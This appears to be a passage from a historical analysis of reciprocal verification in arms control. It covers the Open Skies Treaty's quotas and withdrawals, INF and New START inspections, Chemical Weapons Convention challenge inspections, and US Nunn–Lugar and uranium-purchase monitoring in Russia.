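Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded Eisenhower trying to persuade Khrushchev and Marshal Zhukov of the value of aerial photographs. Eisenhower told Zhukov that the marshal would have given a great many roubles during the war for good ones of the enemy's positions. Both Soviet leaders agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower answered that in peacetime such knowledge would reassure each side against a surprise attack.

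Equal numbers of flights would have benefited Washington more than Moscow. Observation satellites did not exist yet, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2000) explains that only overflights could give Washington the intelligence it needed about forces inside the Soviet Union. Moscow could already learn a lot about the United States because American society was open. Soviet leaders said the plan would simply legalise espionage. In October 1955, Washington offered to extend the flights to other countries, which would have opened American bases overseas, but Moscow rejected that too.

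Eisenhower had another way to get photographs, having approved development of the high-altitude U-2 spy plane a year before the summit (Clear and Block, *The Treaty on Open Skies*, 1999). U-2s flew 24 missions over the Soviet Union from July 1956 until Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. The first American spy satellite programme began that year, and by the late 1960s satellites were more effective than aircraft. By refusing, the Soviet Union therefore delayed American photography of its territory by only a year and got no flights over the United States in return. Satellites probably also made a later agreement easier, because a country that cannot stop others photographing it from space loses less by admitting their aircraft.

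### From 110 flights to 42

President George H. W. Bush revived the proposal in May 1989, partly to test whether Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev meant what he said about openness. Canada persuaded Washington to include the other members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Talks opened in Ottawa in February 1990.

American defence and intelligence analysts had concluded that, with enough notice, the United States could host one flight a week without risking sensitive activities. The United States therefore offered to accept 52 flights a year and asked the Soviet Union, which had more than twice as much land, to accept 110. Unlike the inspection numbers of 1963, the figure of 52 depended only on how much exposure the United States could accept, which American officials could judge without Soviet data.

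Moscow proposed 30 flights over each alliance, with no more than half over any one country, which meant at most 15 over the Soviet Union. In late 1990 the negotiators gave up on a treaty between alliances, and Washington suggested 52 flights for each of the two powers. Moscow would accept no more than 25. It agreed to 52 only after hardliners failed to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991. When the Soviet Union broke up that December, Russia offered 40, in proportion to its smaller territory. The two sides settled on 42 for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus together.

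The negotiators also had to decide where the aircraft could fly and who would supply them. The Soviet Union at first wanted to close large areas for security reasons and to keep aircraft above 10,000 feet over cities and nuclear power plants. It feared hidden sensors on Western aircraft, so it proposed that the host, the country being overflown, provide the plane or that all members share a common fleet. NATO wanted unrestricted routes and the right of each state to use its own aircraft. In November 1991, the Soviet delegation offered to open the whole country if flights over it used Soviet aircraft and sensors. The other governments accepted, although they would have preferred to use their own planes. The final treaty lets any host insist on supplying the aircraft, which is known as the "taxi option".

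The negotiators took longer to agree on sensors. NATO wanted no limits except a ban on eavesdropping equipment, and its list included air samplers that could pick up signs of chemical weapons production. Moscow wanted only optical cameras. As a compromise, the treaty allows still cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and radar. For cameras, the negotiators adopted the Soviet proposal of a ground resolution no better than 30 centimetres, meaning that objects closer together than that blur into one. NATO had asked for 7.5 centimetres, or 15 according to Clear and Block. For radar, they adopted NATO's figure of 3 metres instead of the Soviet figure of 10. According to American officials, these sensors were good enough to distinguish a tank from a truck but usually not to identify the model.

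Moscow also wanted every member to have access to all the photographs. At talks in Budapest in the spring of 1990, the American delegation objected that this would encourage countries to improve their camouflage. The final treaty nevertheless gives every member the right to obtain copies.

The two largest Soviet concessions, the increase from 25 flights to 52 and the opening of the whole country, came after the failed coup. The political change in Moscow probably did more than any formula to bring the sides to agreement, though the taxi option let Soviet officials accept full coverage without trusting Western equipment.

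### How the treaty divides the flights

The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) gives each member a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept in a year, and an active quota, the number it may carry out. The active quota cannot exceed the passive one. Passive quotas roughly follow country size. The two largest were 42 flights each. Germany, France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Turkey and Ukraine each received 12, and Portugal received 2.

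Any two members have the right to the same number of flights over each other. No member may use more than half of its active quota over a single country, or take more than half of that country's passive quota. With quotas of 42, the United States and Russia could each make at most 21 flights a year over the other. Every year a commission of all the members divides up the flights by consensus.

An observing state gives 72 hours' notice before its team arrives, but it reveals the route only after landing, at least 24 hours before the flight. The Congressional Research Service notes that this gives the host time to suspend a sensitive exercise but not to hide large formations along the route. The host may propose changes for weather or safety, but it cannot exclude any point in the country. The host inspects the aircraft beforehand and normally puts at least two monitors and an interpreter on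 board. The aircraft may not circle over a site, and the host need not receive two missions at once. These rules are a form of managed access, but no area is closed, so they protect secrets mainly by limiting the equipment and requiring notice.

The treaty took effect in January 2002, after the Russian parliament took nine years to ratify it, and its obligations grew in steps. Until the end of 2005, members had to accept only 75% of their passive quotas, rounded down, so the United States and the Russia–Belarus group each had to accept 31 flights instead of 42. Aircraft could not use infrared scanners during this period unless both countries agreed. These steps followed fixed dates and did not depend on members' compliance.

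### One year's flights

Negotiators wrote the first allocation into the treaty. The table shows the flights between the Russia–Belarus group and the other members. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg count as one member, Benelux.

| Member | Flights it could make over Russia and Belarus | Flights Russia and Belarus could make over it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | 4 |
| Germany | 3 | 3 |
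| France | 3 | 3 |
| Britain | 3 | 3 |
| Canada | 2 | 2 |
| Italy | 2 | 2 |
| Norway | 2 | 2 |
| Turkey | 2 | 2 |
| Benelux | 1 | 2 |
| Denmark | 1 | 2 |
| Poland | 1 | 0 |
| Greece | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 28 | 26 |

The United States asked for as many flights as the rules allowed, but its allies also wanted to fly over Russia, so it received eight. Russia and Belarus asked for four flights over the United States, and no other country asked for any. All twelve members in the table belonged to NATO by the time the treaty took effect, so the exchange between NATO and the Russian group was nearly even, at 28 flights to 26.

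In 2005, the last year of the opening phase, the United States could again make eight of the 31 flights available over Russia and Belarus. It had to accept up to 31 flights over its own territory, but Russia and Belarus requested only two, and no other member requested any. *Russia, Belarus To Conduct Open Skies Mission over United States* (2005), a US government notice, reported that by June the United States had flown 19 missions over Russia and Belarus since the treaty took effect, while the Russian–Belarusian team was about to begin its third over the United States.

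The imbalance shrank but lasted. The Heritage Foundation (2020), an American think tank, cites State Department figures of 18 American flights over Russia in 2019 to Russia's eight. Over the treaty's life, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Treaty on Open Skies* (2020) says, the United States flew over Russia about twice as often as the reverse, including flights shared with other countries. Moniz and Nunn, in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on U.S. Withdrawal*, put the ratio at about three to one. Russia could have asked for more flights, so the difference came from how the two governments used their equal rights.

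### Equal numbers, unequal information

The Russian Foreign Ministry complained that an equal exchange of flights still gave the West more information. When one NATO country photographed Russia, the others could get copies. NATO countries did not fly over each other, so Russia could not get photographs of them from anyone else. In the first allocation, each NATO member could obtain images from all 28 flights over Russia and Belarus, while Russia had only the 26 flights of its own group, spread over eleven countries.

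Moscow itself asked for shared images in 1990, when it still had Warsaw Pact allies and worried that Western cameras would be better than its own. Sharing removed much of that worry, but it began to favour the West because the Warsaw Pact dissolved and most of its members later joined NATO. A rule on information that looks neutral at signing can become lopsided when alliances change, even if the quotas stay the same.

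Russia probably lost little from this. Most observers said, publicly or to Congressional Research Service analysts, that the flights would add little to what Washington and Moscow already knew about each other from satellites. The United States, with the better satellites, needed the photographs least, and senators reviewing the treaty in 1992 and 1993 doubted that it was worth paying for 42 flights a year. Aircraft did have some advantages, since they could fly below clouds and satellites followed predictable orbits.

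Countries without satellites gained more, because the flights gave most of them their first chance to collect this kind of military information themselves. The Russian Foreign Ministry said in 2020 that Russia had hosted over 500 missions. Davis, in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, puts the total for all members at more than 1,500.

Equal quotas therefore ended the argument over whether a country twice as large should accept twice as many flights, and they let each government decide how many flights it wanted within the limit, though they did not make the information equal. But because of sensor limits and satellites, each extra flight exposed fairly little. In 1955, when each flight would have exposed a great deal, the same offer of equality failed. Equal quotas seem to work best when neither side loses much if the other's flights are more valuable.

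### Restrictions in return for restrictions

Governments also used reciprocity to retaliate. In 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. The Russian Foreign Ministry said foreign crews had flown back and forth over the small region for about 1,600 kilometres in a single mission, disrupting its only international airport. It argued that an aircraft could still reach any point in Kaliningrad, and that one flight could photograph at least 77% of the region, compared with 2.7% of Alaska under the American distance limit there. Other members replied that the restriction broke the treaty and reduced coverage of an important military area. The ministry's percentages assume the widest permitted camera coverage, and an aircraft that can reach any point may still be unable to photograph several distant sites in one mission.

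The dispute over Georgia was about whether two breakaway regions belonged to it, which more aerial photographs could not settle. From 2010, Russia barred flights within 10 kilometres of the regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which it recognises as independent states. The treaty forbids flights that close to the border of a non-member, so applying the rule there treated the regions as separate countries. By Moscow's count, the restricted strip covered only about 0.02% of Russian territory. Georgia responded in 2012 by banning Russian flights over its territory. In 2018 Russia offered to open the strip if Georgia accepted its flights again, but the two countries reached no agreement.

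BITS (2018), a research centre in Berlin, reports that Georgia refused to support any distribution of quotas that included a Russian flight over Georgia. Because the commission works by consensus, this stopped all 34 members from making regular quota flights in 2018. Flights resumed the next year, when Russia, by its own account, did not ask to fly over Georgia.

In 2017 the United States responded to the Russian restrictions by limiting the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and ending overnight accommodation at two air bases that Russian crews used. Russia then reduced the number of airfields open to American observation aircraft. In September 2018, the United States was the only one of 23 countries to refuse to certify a new Russian aircraft equipped with a digital camera. It later reversed the decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies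 Treaty*.

There is little evidence that these countermeasures restored access. Russia kept the Kaliningrad limit, and in September 2019 it refused part of an American–Canadian flight over a large military exercise. Russia said that crowded airspace made the flight unsafe and that it had offered other dates. In February 2020 it allowed the United States, Estonia and Lithuania to fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad, but by then the United States had been threatening to leave the treaty for months. Davis thinks Russia may have timed the concession to influence the American debate. If so, the threat to leave achieved more than the matching restrictions, although the concession came too late to keep the United States in the treaty.

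### Two withdrawals

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the American withdrawal on 21 May 2020. In *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), he accused Russia of turning its obligations on and off at will, citing Kaliningrad, the Georgian border and the refused flight over the exercise. He also alleged that Russia was using its photographs to select targets in the United States and Europe. The United States published few details of this allegation, and the treaty does not prohibit using the photographs this way. Richard Grenell, the acting director of national intelligence, said Russia was "unwilling to reciprocate on equal terms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump plans to exit arms control treaty with Russia* (2020).

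The Russian Foreign Ministry denied any violation. It said Washington, with the Soviet Union in mind, had insisted in the original talks on opening all of each member's territory, and now objected when Russia used the same right. It blamed the Trump administration's hostility to arms control.

Both accounts leave out inconvenient facts. From 2005 to 2017, the State Department expressed serious concerns about Russia in its public compliance reports but did not formally find a violation. It first did so in 2018, in the first report drafted entirely by the Trump administration. Yet American allies also thought Russia was breaking some of the rules. Twelve European governments said so in May 2020, while regretting the American decision to withdraw and promising to stay in the treaty. They had more to lose than the United States, since many had little or no satellite imagery of their own.

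The United States left the treaty on 22 November 2020, ending the equality on which the treaty depended. Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but American allies could still photograph Russia and might pass on the images. Russia could still fly over American forces in Europe, and it moved its flights over the United States to European countries. It demanded written promises that the remaining members would not share data on Russia with the United States or close areas containing American bases to Russian flights.

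On 22 December Russia gave the other members until 1 January to accept its terms in legally binding form. Sixteen European members rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking. Graef notes in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that Russia had already stopped its own flights and imposed quarantine rules that made timely foreign missions practically impossible. In January 2021 Russia began the domestic steps for withdrawal but said it might reconsider if the United States returned to the treaty.

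As a candidate, Joe Biden had condemned the American withdrawal, but rejoining would normally have needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. In March 2021 his State Department told allies that returning while Russia continued to break the rules would send the "wrong message". On 27 May his administration told Moscow that it would not rejoin. Russia gave formal notice of withdrawal three weeks later and left on 18 December 2021.

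The 32 remaining members failed to agree on quotas for 2022 before the end of 2021, and with Russia gone, NATO members had much less to photograph. According to *MFA* (2025), a report by the Belarusian state news agency BelTA, a Belarusian diplomat told the treaty's review conference in October 2025 that the two withdrawals had reduced the area the treaty covers by 80%. Belarus was still a member but had no observation aircraft. It had asked Germany and Romania about using one of theirs, and they had replied that political and military conditions made even discussing it impossible.

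## The INF Treaty: mutual inspections that shrank over time

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It let each side send inspectors into the other's missile bases, whereas Open Skies let governments photograph each other's territory from the air. Early in 1987 the United States had demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site at short notice. By the autumn it had dropped the demand, although Moscow was accepting more inspection than ever before.

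### The American demand

The treaty's main target was the SS-20, a Soviet missile that carried three warheads, travelled on a mobile launcher and could reach all of Western Europe. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, the two leaders agreed in principle that each country would keep only 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles, with none in Europe. That limit would have allowed the Soviet Union to keep 33 SS-20s.

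On 12 March 1987 American negotiators in Geneva proposed a way to verify such a limit. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988), a staff history prepared for the Senate, lists the main elements. Each side would declare its missiles and facilities, let the other side watch the missiles being destroyed, and accept continuous monitoring at declared facilities. Inspectors would also be able to visit undeclared "suspect sites" at short notice.

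An official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* said the host country would have no right to refuse an inspection. In principle, Soviet inspectors could ask to see CIA headquarters, but the official expected restraint because Americans could then ask to see the KGB's. Each country would also station about 200 people at six to 14 of the other's facilities. Few American officials thought Moscow would accept the whole package.

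Some resistance came from the Western side before Moscow had replied. Soviet inspectors would also visit American missile bases in Western Europe, and the host governments had complained about the draft. A senior official told the Los Angeles Times (*Reagan Hails ‘Breakthrough’ on Euromissiles*) that Washington might limit suspect-site visits to places with a demonstrated connection to the missiles.

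### How much Moscow accepted

The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents, concludes that the Soviet Union surprised the Americans by accepting inspections at "any time and place". On 14 April, Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz more extensive inspections than the United States was prepared to accept.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency gives Moscow less credit. The Soviet draft treaty of 27 April included most of the American measures in some form, but it left out inspections of suspect sites and inspections to check the initial data. Moscow also asked for access that Washington had not offered, including to private factories and to American bases in other countries. In June, Soviet negotiators still could not explain important parts of their proposal. They resisted short-notice inspections and assumed that inspectors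 would only count the missiles their hosts showed them.

The agency had an interest in presenting American policy as consistent, but its account of the drafts is specific enough to take seriously. Gorbachev probably accepted intrusive inspection in principle in the spring, but his negotiators took until the summer to turn it into proposals. Moscow therefore had not simply agreed to the American text before Washington withdrew it, though by August American officials had good reason to think that Moscow might agree to most of it.

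### Who objected in Washington

By early July, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger questioned whether the two sides could ever agree on the American inspection demands, in a memo now in the Reagan Library's *INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Agreement Materials (3)*. If they trusted each other enough for effective on-site inspection, he wrote, they would probably not need a treaty. On 8 July Frank Carlucci, the national security adviser, warned that verification could become the main fight in the Senate and recommended the tightest arrangements possible.

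On 22 July 1987, Gorbachev agreed to give up the last 100 warheads and ban the missiles worldwide. By early August, Carlucci had told reporters that the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American factories was dividing the intelligence agencies and worrying allies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987). Some agencies wanted exemptions from a plan that allowed inspections at two hours' notice.

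In late August, Reagan approved a new position that dropped continuous inspection of missile plants and sharply limited visits to suspect sites. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* said the main reason was opposition from intelligence agencies and European allies, and described the worldwide ban as a secondary reason. The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Energy Department wanted to keep inspectors away from intelligence equipment and nuclear weapons technology. Britain and West Germany worried about their own bases near American missile sites.

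There is less evidence about defence contractors. A Pentagon official told Time that the idea of Soviet inspectors in a Martin-Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall", but that describes the Pentagon's reaction, not necessarily the company's.

The White House said publicly that the worldwide ban had made the earlier demands unnecessary. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history, after Gorbachev accepted the ban, Washington weighed the benefits of suspect-site inspections against Soviet access to sensitive facilities and private property, and decided it was better off without them. The ban cannot be the whole explanation, because allies had already complained in March, when the plan still allowed 100 warheads. But it gave the administration an acceptable reason to drop a demand that had become uncomfortable.

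### What the treaty allowed

The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and sites, with photographs and technical data. After the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, inspectors had 90 days to check these lists at the declared sites. They then watched the Soviet Union destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

For 13 years each side could also make short-notice visits to current and former missile sites on the lists. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Agency to Check Treaty Compliance* reports a quota of 20 visits a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, a total of 185 per side. A team announced its arrival at least 16 hours ahead but named the site only after landing. The host then had nine hours to take the inspectors there. Inspectors could look inside any structure or container big enough to hold a banned missile, one of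 its stages or a launcher.

Like the early limits under Open Skies, the INF inspection quotas changed on fixed dates whether or not the other side had complied. The reductions made sense because the last missiles were due to be gone after three years, and inspectors would then have mostly empty bases to check. Any missiles the Soviet Union had hidden would also become less reliable with age, because the Soviets could not test that type openly.

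Moscow revived the idea of continuous monitoring. In October 1987 Soviet officials disclosed that the first stage of the SS-20 looked much like that of the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty did not limit. Inspectors could not easily tell the two stages apart, so a factory making SS-25s might secretly make SS-20s. Moscow proposed that Americans watch the gate of its assembly plant at Votkinsk, and the United States accepted Soviet monitors at a missile plant in Magna, Utah.

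Each side could keep 30 inspectors at the other's plant. The inspectors could scan the contents of every missile canister that left the plant and open eight a year to measure the stages inside. The Soviet Union also agreed to open the roofs of its SS-25 garages and move the missiles out where satellites could see them, whenever the United States asked, up to six times a year.

### Why a ban needed less access than a cap

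Under a complete ban, a single missile outside the agreed disposal process proves a violation, and so does a single test. If the treaty had instead let Moscow keep 33 SS-20s, an American who saw one on a road could not have known whether it was legal without a count of all the others. Factories, crews and test flights would also have remained legal.

Paul Nitze, a senior American arms control adviser, made this argument in a speech a week after the signing. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988) reprints the speech. Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide some missiles and that only inspections anywhere and at any time offered hope of ruling this out. But he argued that the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles, train their crews or maintain their bases without the United States noticing, and that missiles without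 this support would have no military significance.

This only seems to contradict Coe and Vaynman's point that a limit of zero needs more access than a limit of a hundred, because they had a ban on all nuclear weapons in mind. The INF Treaty banned one class of missile and left both countries with thousands of other nuclear weapons. Carlucci himself pointed out that SS-25s could cover the SS-20s' targets in Europe, so Moscow had little to gain by hiding SS-20s.

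Nitze's argument did not convince everyone. A February 1988 newspaper report in the same CIA file describes Pentagon officials still arguing over whether the declared total of about 650 SS-20s was complete. Inspections at declared sites were unlikely to find any missiles left out of that total.

### Managed access in the Chemical Weapons Convention

In 1984 the United States proposed a worldwide ban on chemical weapons, with inspections of suspect sites on demand. By December 1987, Nitze said, Moscow had agreed in principle to such "challenge inspections" with no right of refusal. He said that protecting unrelated secrets was one of the problems still to be solved.

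Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention could not limit inspections to declared sites, as the INF Treaty had. Many ordinary chemical plants can make ingredients for poison gas, and chemical weapons, unlike missiles, can be stockpiled in secret without test flights. Britain held practice inspections at some of its sensitive military sites to learn how much it could show without revealing secrets. In 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed giving the host more time and more control over access. The convention, which took effect in 1997, lets members request inspections anywhere but allows the host to protect sensitive information through managed access.

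A challenge inspection works as follows:

1. A member names a site in another member's territory and explains its suspicion. The convention's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, which takes 31 votes.
2. The host receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. Within 12 hours of the landing, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site.
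3. Within 24 hours of the landing, the host accepts the boundary in the request or proposes another, which should enclose the whole of the requested area. It must bring the team to the boundary within 36 hours.
4. The team watches the exits while the two sides negotiate over the boundary for up to 72 hours. If they cannot agree, the host's version stands.
5. The host must allow access inside the requested boundary no later than 108 hours after the landing. It negotiates with the team over what the inspectors may see in each place.
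6. The team has 84 hours to inspect, unless the host agrees to more. It then reports its findings, including how far the host cooperated, and the Executive Council considers whether the host broke the convention.

During the inspection, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether relevant chemicals are present. It can also ask inspectors to choose a number of rooms at random. If one of 20 rooms contains evidence and inspectors may enter five, they have a 25% chance of choosing it. A host with something to hide cannot know which rooms they will pick, so it would have to clean up everywhere. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way.

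These rules could give a host five days from the first notice until inspectors enter, much longer than under the INF Treaty. The delay matters less if traces of chemicals survive a clean-up and the team can check vehicles leaving the site. The voting rule also favours inspection more than the test ban treaty's does, because an inspection goes ahead unless council members vote to stop it.

The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to deny an inspection that could threaten national security and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

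### When the side asking for access expects a refusal

*Time* reported that some American hard-liners saw the INF inspection demands as a way to make Moscow reject a treaty. Other officials may have asked for more at first than they expected to get. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, offered a third explanation, that nobody had thought seriously about what Soviet inspections would mean for American facilities.

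Some supporters of the demand clearly wanted the access. Representative Jack Kemp had said that any INF treaty must include inspections of suspect sites on demand, and Senator Orrin Hatch, normally a Reagan ally, criticised the retreat. Other supporters probably backed the demand for tactical reasons.

The talks on long-range missiles partly test the official explanation. START would cap those missiles instead of banning them, so by Nitze's reasoning it needed suspect-site inspections, and Moscow accepted them in principle in December 1987. But the treaty signed in 1991 limited these inspections to a short list of factories. Elsewhere, either government could request a special visit, but the host could refuse. If the worldwide ban had been the main reason for the American retreat in 1987, START should have given inspectors much wider access than it did.

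Reciprocity can expose an insincere demand for access, because the government making it must be ready to grant the same access. But a government that expects a refusal has little reason to work out the drawbacks of granting it. In March 1987 the American proposal already gave Soviet inspectors equal rights, but the agencies' objections became decisive only once Moscow seemed likely to agree. Practice inspections at a government's own sites, like the British ones, are therefore better evidence of sincerity than a draft treaty that offers equal rights.

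Offers of access can be tactical too. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency complained that Moscow publicly advertised stricter inspections than the Americans wanted while its negotiators provided few details. On the day of the signing, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev offered to let inspectors count the bombs on each bomber, according to the National Security Archive. Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that." A government risks little by making an offer that the other side is sure to refuse. But the Soviet Union also let American monitors live beside the Votkinsk plant, which is stronger evidence that it meant much of what it proposed.

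### New START and the end of inspections

As Baker notes, the two powers tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to long-range ones, which mattered more to both. START reused much of the INF inspection system, and American monitors stayed at Votkinsk until START expired in December 2009.

INF inspections ended in May 2001. In 2014 the United States, relying on its own intelligence, accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's launch container. American officials did not attend, arguing that a static display could not show how far the missile could fly. The treaty ended that August after the United States withdrew.

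New START took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, as the treaty counted them, and allowed each 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could take place at bases with deployed weapons, and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. Inspectors at a missile base could choose one missile and count its warheads, which the host kept under covers that hid their design. The quota was much lower than the total number of inspections under START, but one visit could now serve several purposes.

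Both countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia withdrew its sites from inspection. Russia said Western sanctions on flights and visas prevented its own inspectors from making equal use of their rights. The United States replied that Russian teams could still travel.

In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, though his government promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits. He said the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases while asking to inspect Russian nuclear sites. Whatever his other motives, he had a plausible security concern, since a country at war has more reason to hide the condition of its bases. The United States responded that year by withholding its own data and revoking Russian inspectors'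 visas.

In September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty ended, but this would not have restored inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, almost six years after the last inspection.

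## US payments for access to former Soviet weapons sites

In 1992, while American and Russian inspectors were visiting each other's missile bases under the INF Treaty, the United States began paying Russia to secure and destroy old weapons. The payments also bought access to the weapons sites, which American officials visited to check how Russia used the money.

The Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which most people called Nunn–Lugar, began in November 1991, three months after the failed coup against Gorbachev. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar feared that a disintegrating Soviet Union would lose control of its nuclear weapons or that someone would steal and sell them. Their amendment let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its budget on transporting, storing and destroying Soviet nuclear and chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative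 Threat Reduction* (2015) traces how the programme grew from this emergency measure.

At first the Pentagon mostly sent equipment, such as cranes, railcars and cutting tools. By the mid-1990s the recipient governments said they could no longer afford to do the work, so the Pentagon hired companies to do it. Congress had provided more than $3 billion by 2001, according to *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO put the total authorised by 2003, including the Energy and State Departments' programmes, at $6.4 billion. In 2012 the Russian Foreign Ministry put spending on Nunn–Lugar at $5 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Threatens to End US-Backed Disarmament Program*.

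According to Collina's *Nunn-Lugar Program’s Future Uncertain*, by that year the programme had helped remove all nuclear weapons from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads, destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles and improve security at two dozen warhead storage sites.

### How a payment became a site visit

The money gave American officials a right to see what Russia did with the aid, which is much narrower than a right to check what weapons Russia had. A payment led to a visit in several steps:

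1. Congress provided money for the year, and the president certified that Russia was committed to conditions set by law, such as complying with arms control agreements.
2. The *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992), which officials called the umbrella agreement, gave Washington a general right to examine how Russia used the aid, "if possible" at the site itself. It also let Americans inspect the records until three years after the agreement ended.
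3. For each type of work, the two governments signed an implementing agreement that set out the tasks, their order and the access to the site.
4. The Pentagon signed fixed-price contracts and paid for each stage only after an American official had accepted the work.
5. Separate audit teams could check the equipment up to three times a year for each project, with 30 days' notice.
6. If Russia refused access or failed to meet a condition, Washington could withhold later payments.

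Russia did not admit Americans to its warhead storage sites. Instead, Russian staff photographed the equipment there with American cameras, including an identifying mark in each picture, and the auditors compared the photographs with their lists. Russia moved some items, such as railcars for carrying warheads, to places where Americans could look at them.

Paying in stages probably secured more access than the formal audits did. From 1999 Russia turned audit teams away from sites where it was destroying missiles and bombers, which the Pentagon considered a breach of the agreements. Programme managers, who approved the work before payment, could usually still visit. Across all the recipient countries, audit teams carried out 14 of their 23 planned visits in 2000, while managers made 70 visits in the five months from October. The auditors had nothing to offer in return for access, because they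 were checking equipment, such as cranes, that Russia already had. Pentagon officials said the missed audits did not matter, because they learned enough from the managers and from intelligence. GAO agreed that they could account for at least 95% of the aid.

The Energy Department and the Pentagon also paid for fences, alarms and cameras at sites that thieves might target. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) shows that progress depended heavily on the type of site.

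| Type of site | Sites or buildings secured by early 2003 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Russian Navy warhead sites | 33 of 36 | 92% |
| Buildings with civilian nuclear material or naval fuel | 85 of 110 | 77% |
| Buildings in the nuclear weapons complex | 14 of 133 | 11% |
| Biological research sites | 2 of 49 | 4% |

The Russian Navy had asked for help in 1998 and cooperated. The weapons complex held most of Russia's weapons-usable uranium and plutonium, but Russia would not let Americans visit or start work at nearly three quarters of the complex's buildings. The Energy Department had extra money after the September 2001 attacks but could not spend it there, so it spent more on other work, such as maintaining equipment it had already installed. The United States was willing to pay at all these sites, so access depended mostly on what visitors might see and whether the people in charge wanted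 help.

### Buying Russia's weapons uranium

In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads over 20 years, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Russia would first dilute it from about 90% of the isotope uranium-235 to at most 5%, so that American power stations could use it as fuel. *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*, by the former Russian officials Pavlov and Rybachenkov, describes the purchase as a commercial deal that benefited both countries, in contrast to Nunn–Lugar aid.

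Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) describes how American monitors followed the uranium through four Russian plants. Weapons parts arrived in sealed containers. The monitors measured gamma rays from the uranium-235 inside, without opening the containers, to confirm that the uranium was weapons-grade. Russian workers then cut the parts into shavings and burned them to make an oxide, which the Americans sealed in canisters. Other plants turned the oxide into a gas and mixed it with uranium enriched to only 1.5%. The monitoring teams took 2,500 to 3,000 measurements a year.

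The United States gained this access gradually. Deliveries began in June 1995, but the first monitoring visit took place only in February 1996. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) found that about a third of the fuel delivered by the end of 1998 had left Russia before monitoring applied at the relevant plant. The US government had chosen to get the uranium out quickly while the two governments worked out the monitoring rules.

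In October 1996 Russia's atomic energy ministry agreed to stronger monitoring in return for $100 million. The Americans would gain access to the areas where the weapons parts arrived, use their own portable detectors, and install instruments to monitor the blending continuously. The American buyer, USEC, paid the money that December as an advance on future deliveries, so it was closer to a loan than a gift. At 5% interest, for example, paying a year early would have cost USEC about $5 million. The advance was probably worth far more than that to the ministry, which was desperately short of cash.

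By February 1998 the Energy Department reported that Russia had carried out 95% of the measures linked to the advance, but the rest included some of the most useful ones. The first set of continuous instruments was installed two years late, and a ministry official called it a pilot test and said there were no specific plans for the other two blending plants. American officials said that without instruments at all three plants, they could not be highly confident that all the fuel came from weapons-grade uranium. The United States later installed remote monitoring at the blending plants.

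Two to four Americans worked from a permanent office at the Novouralsk plant and could visit the plant daily. At the other plants, monitors could make up to six visits a year, each lasting up to five days. Monitors had made 359 visits to Russian plants by the time deliveries were 95% complete, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Deliveries are 95 percent complete*. Russian technicians operated the detectors while the Americans watched.

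Russian monitors could visit American plants in return, to check that the fuel did not go into American weapons. They made seven visits between 1996 and 1998. Washington gave up little by allowing these visits, since it no longer needed new uranium for weapons.

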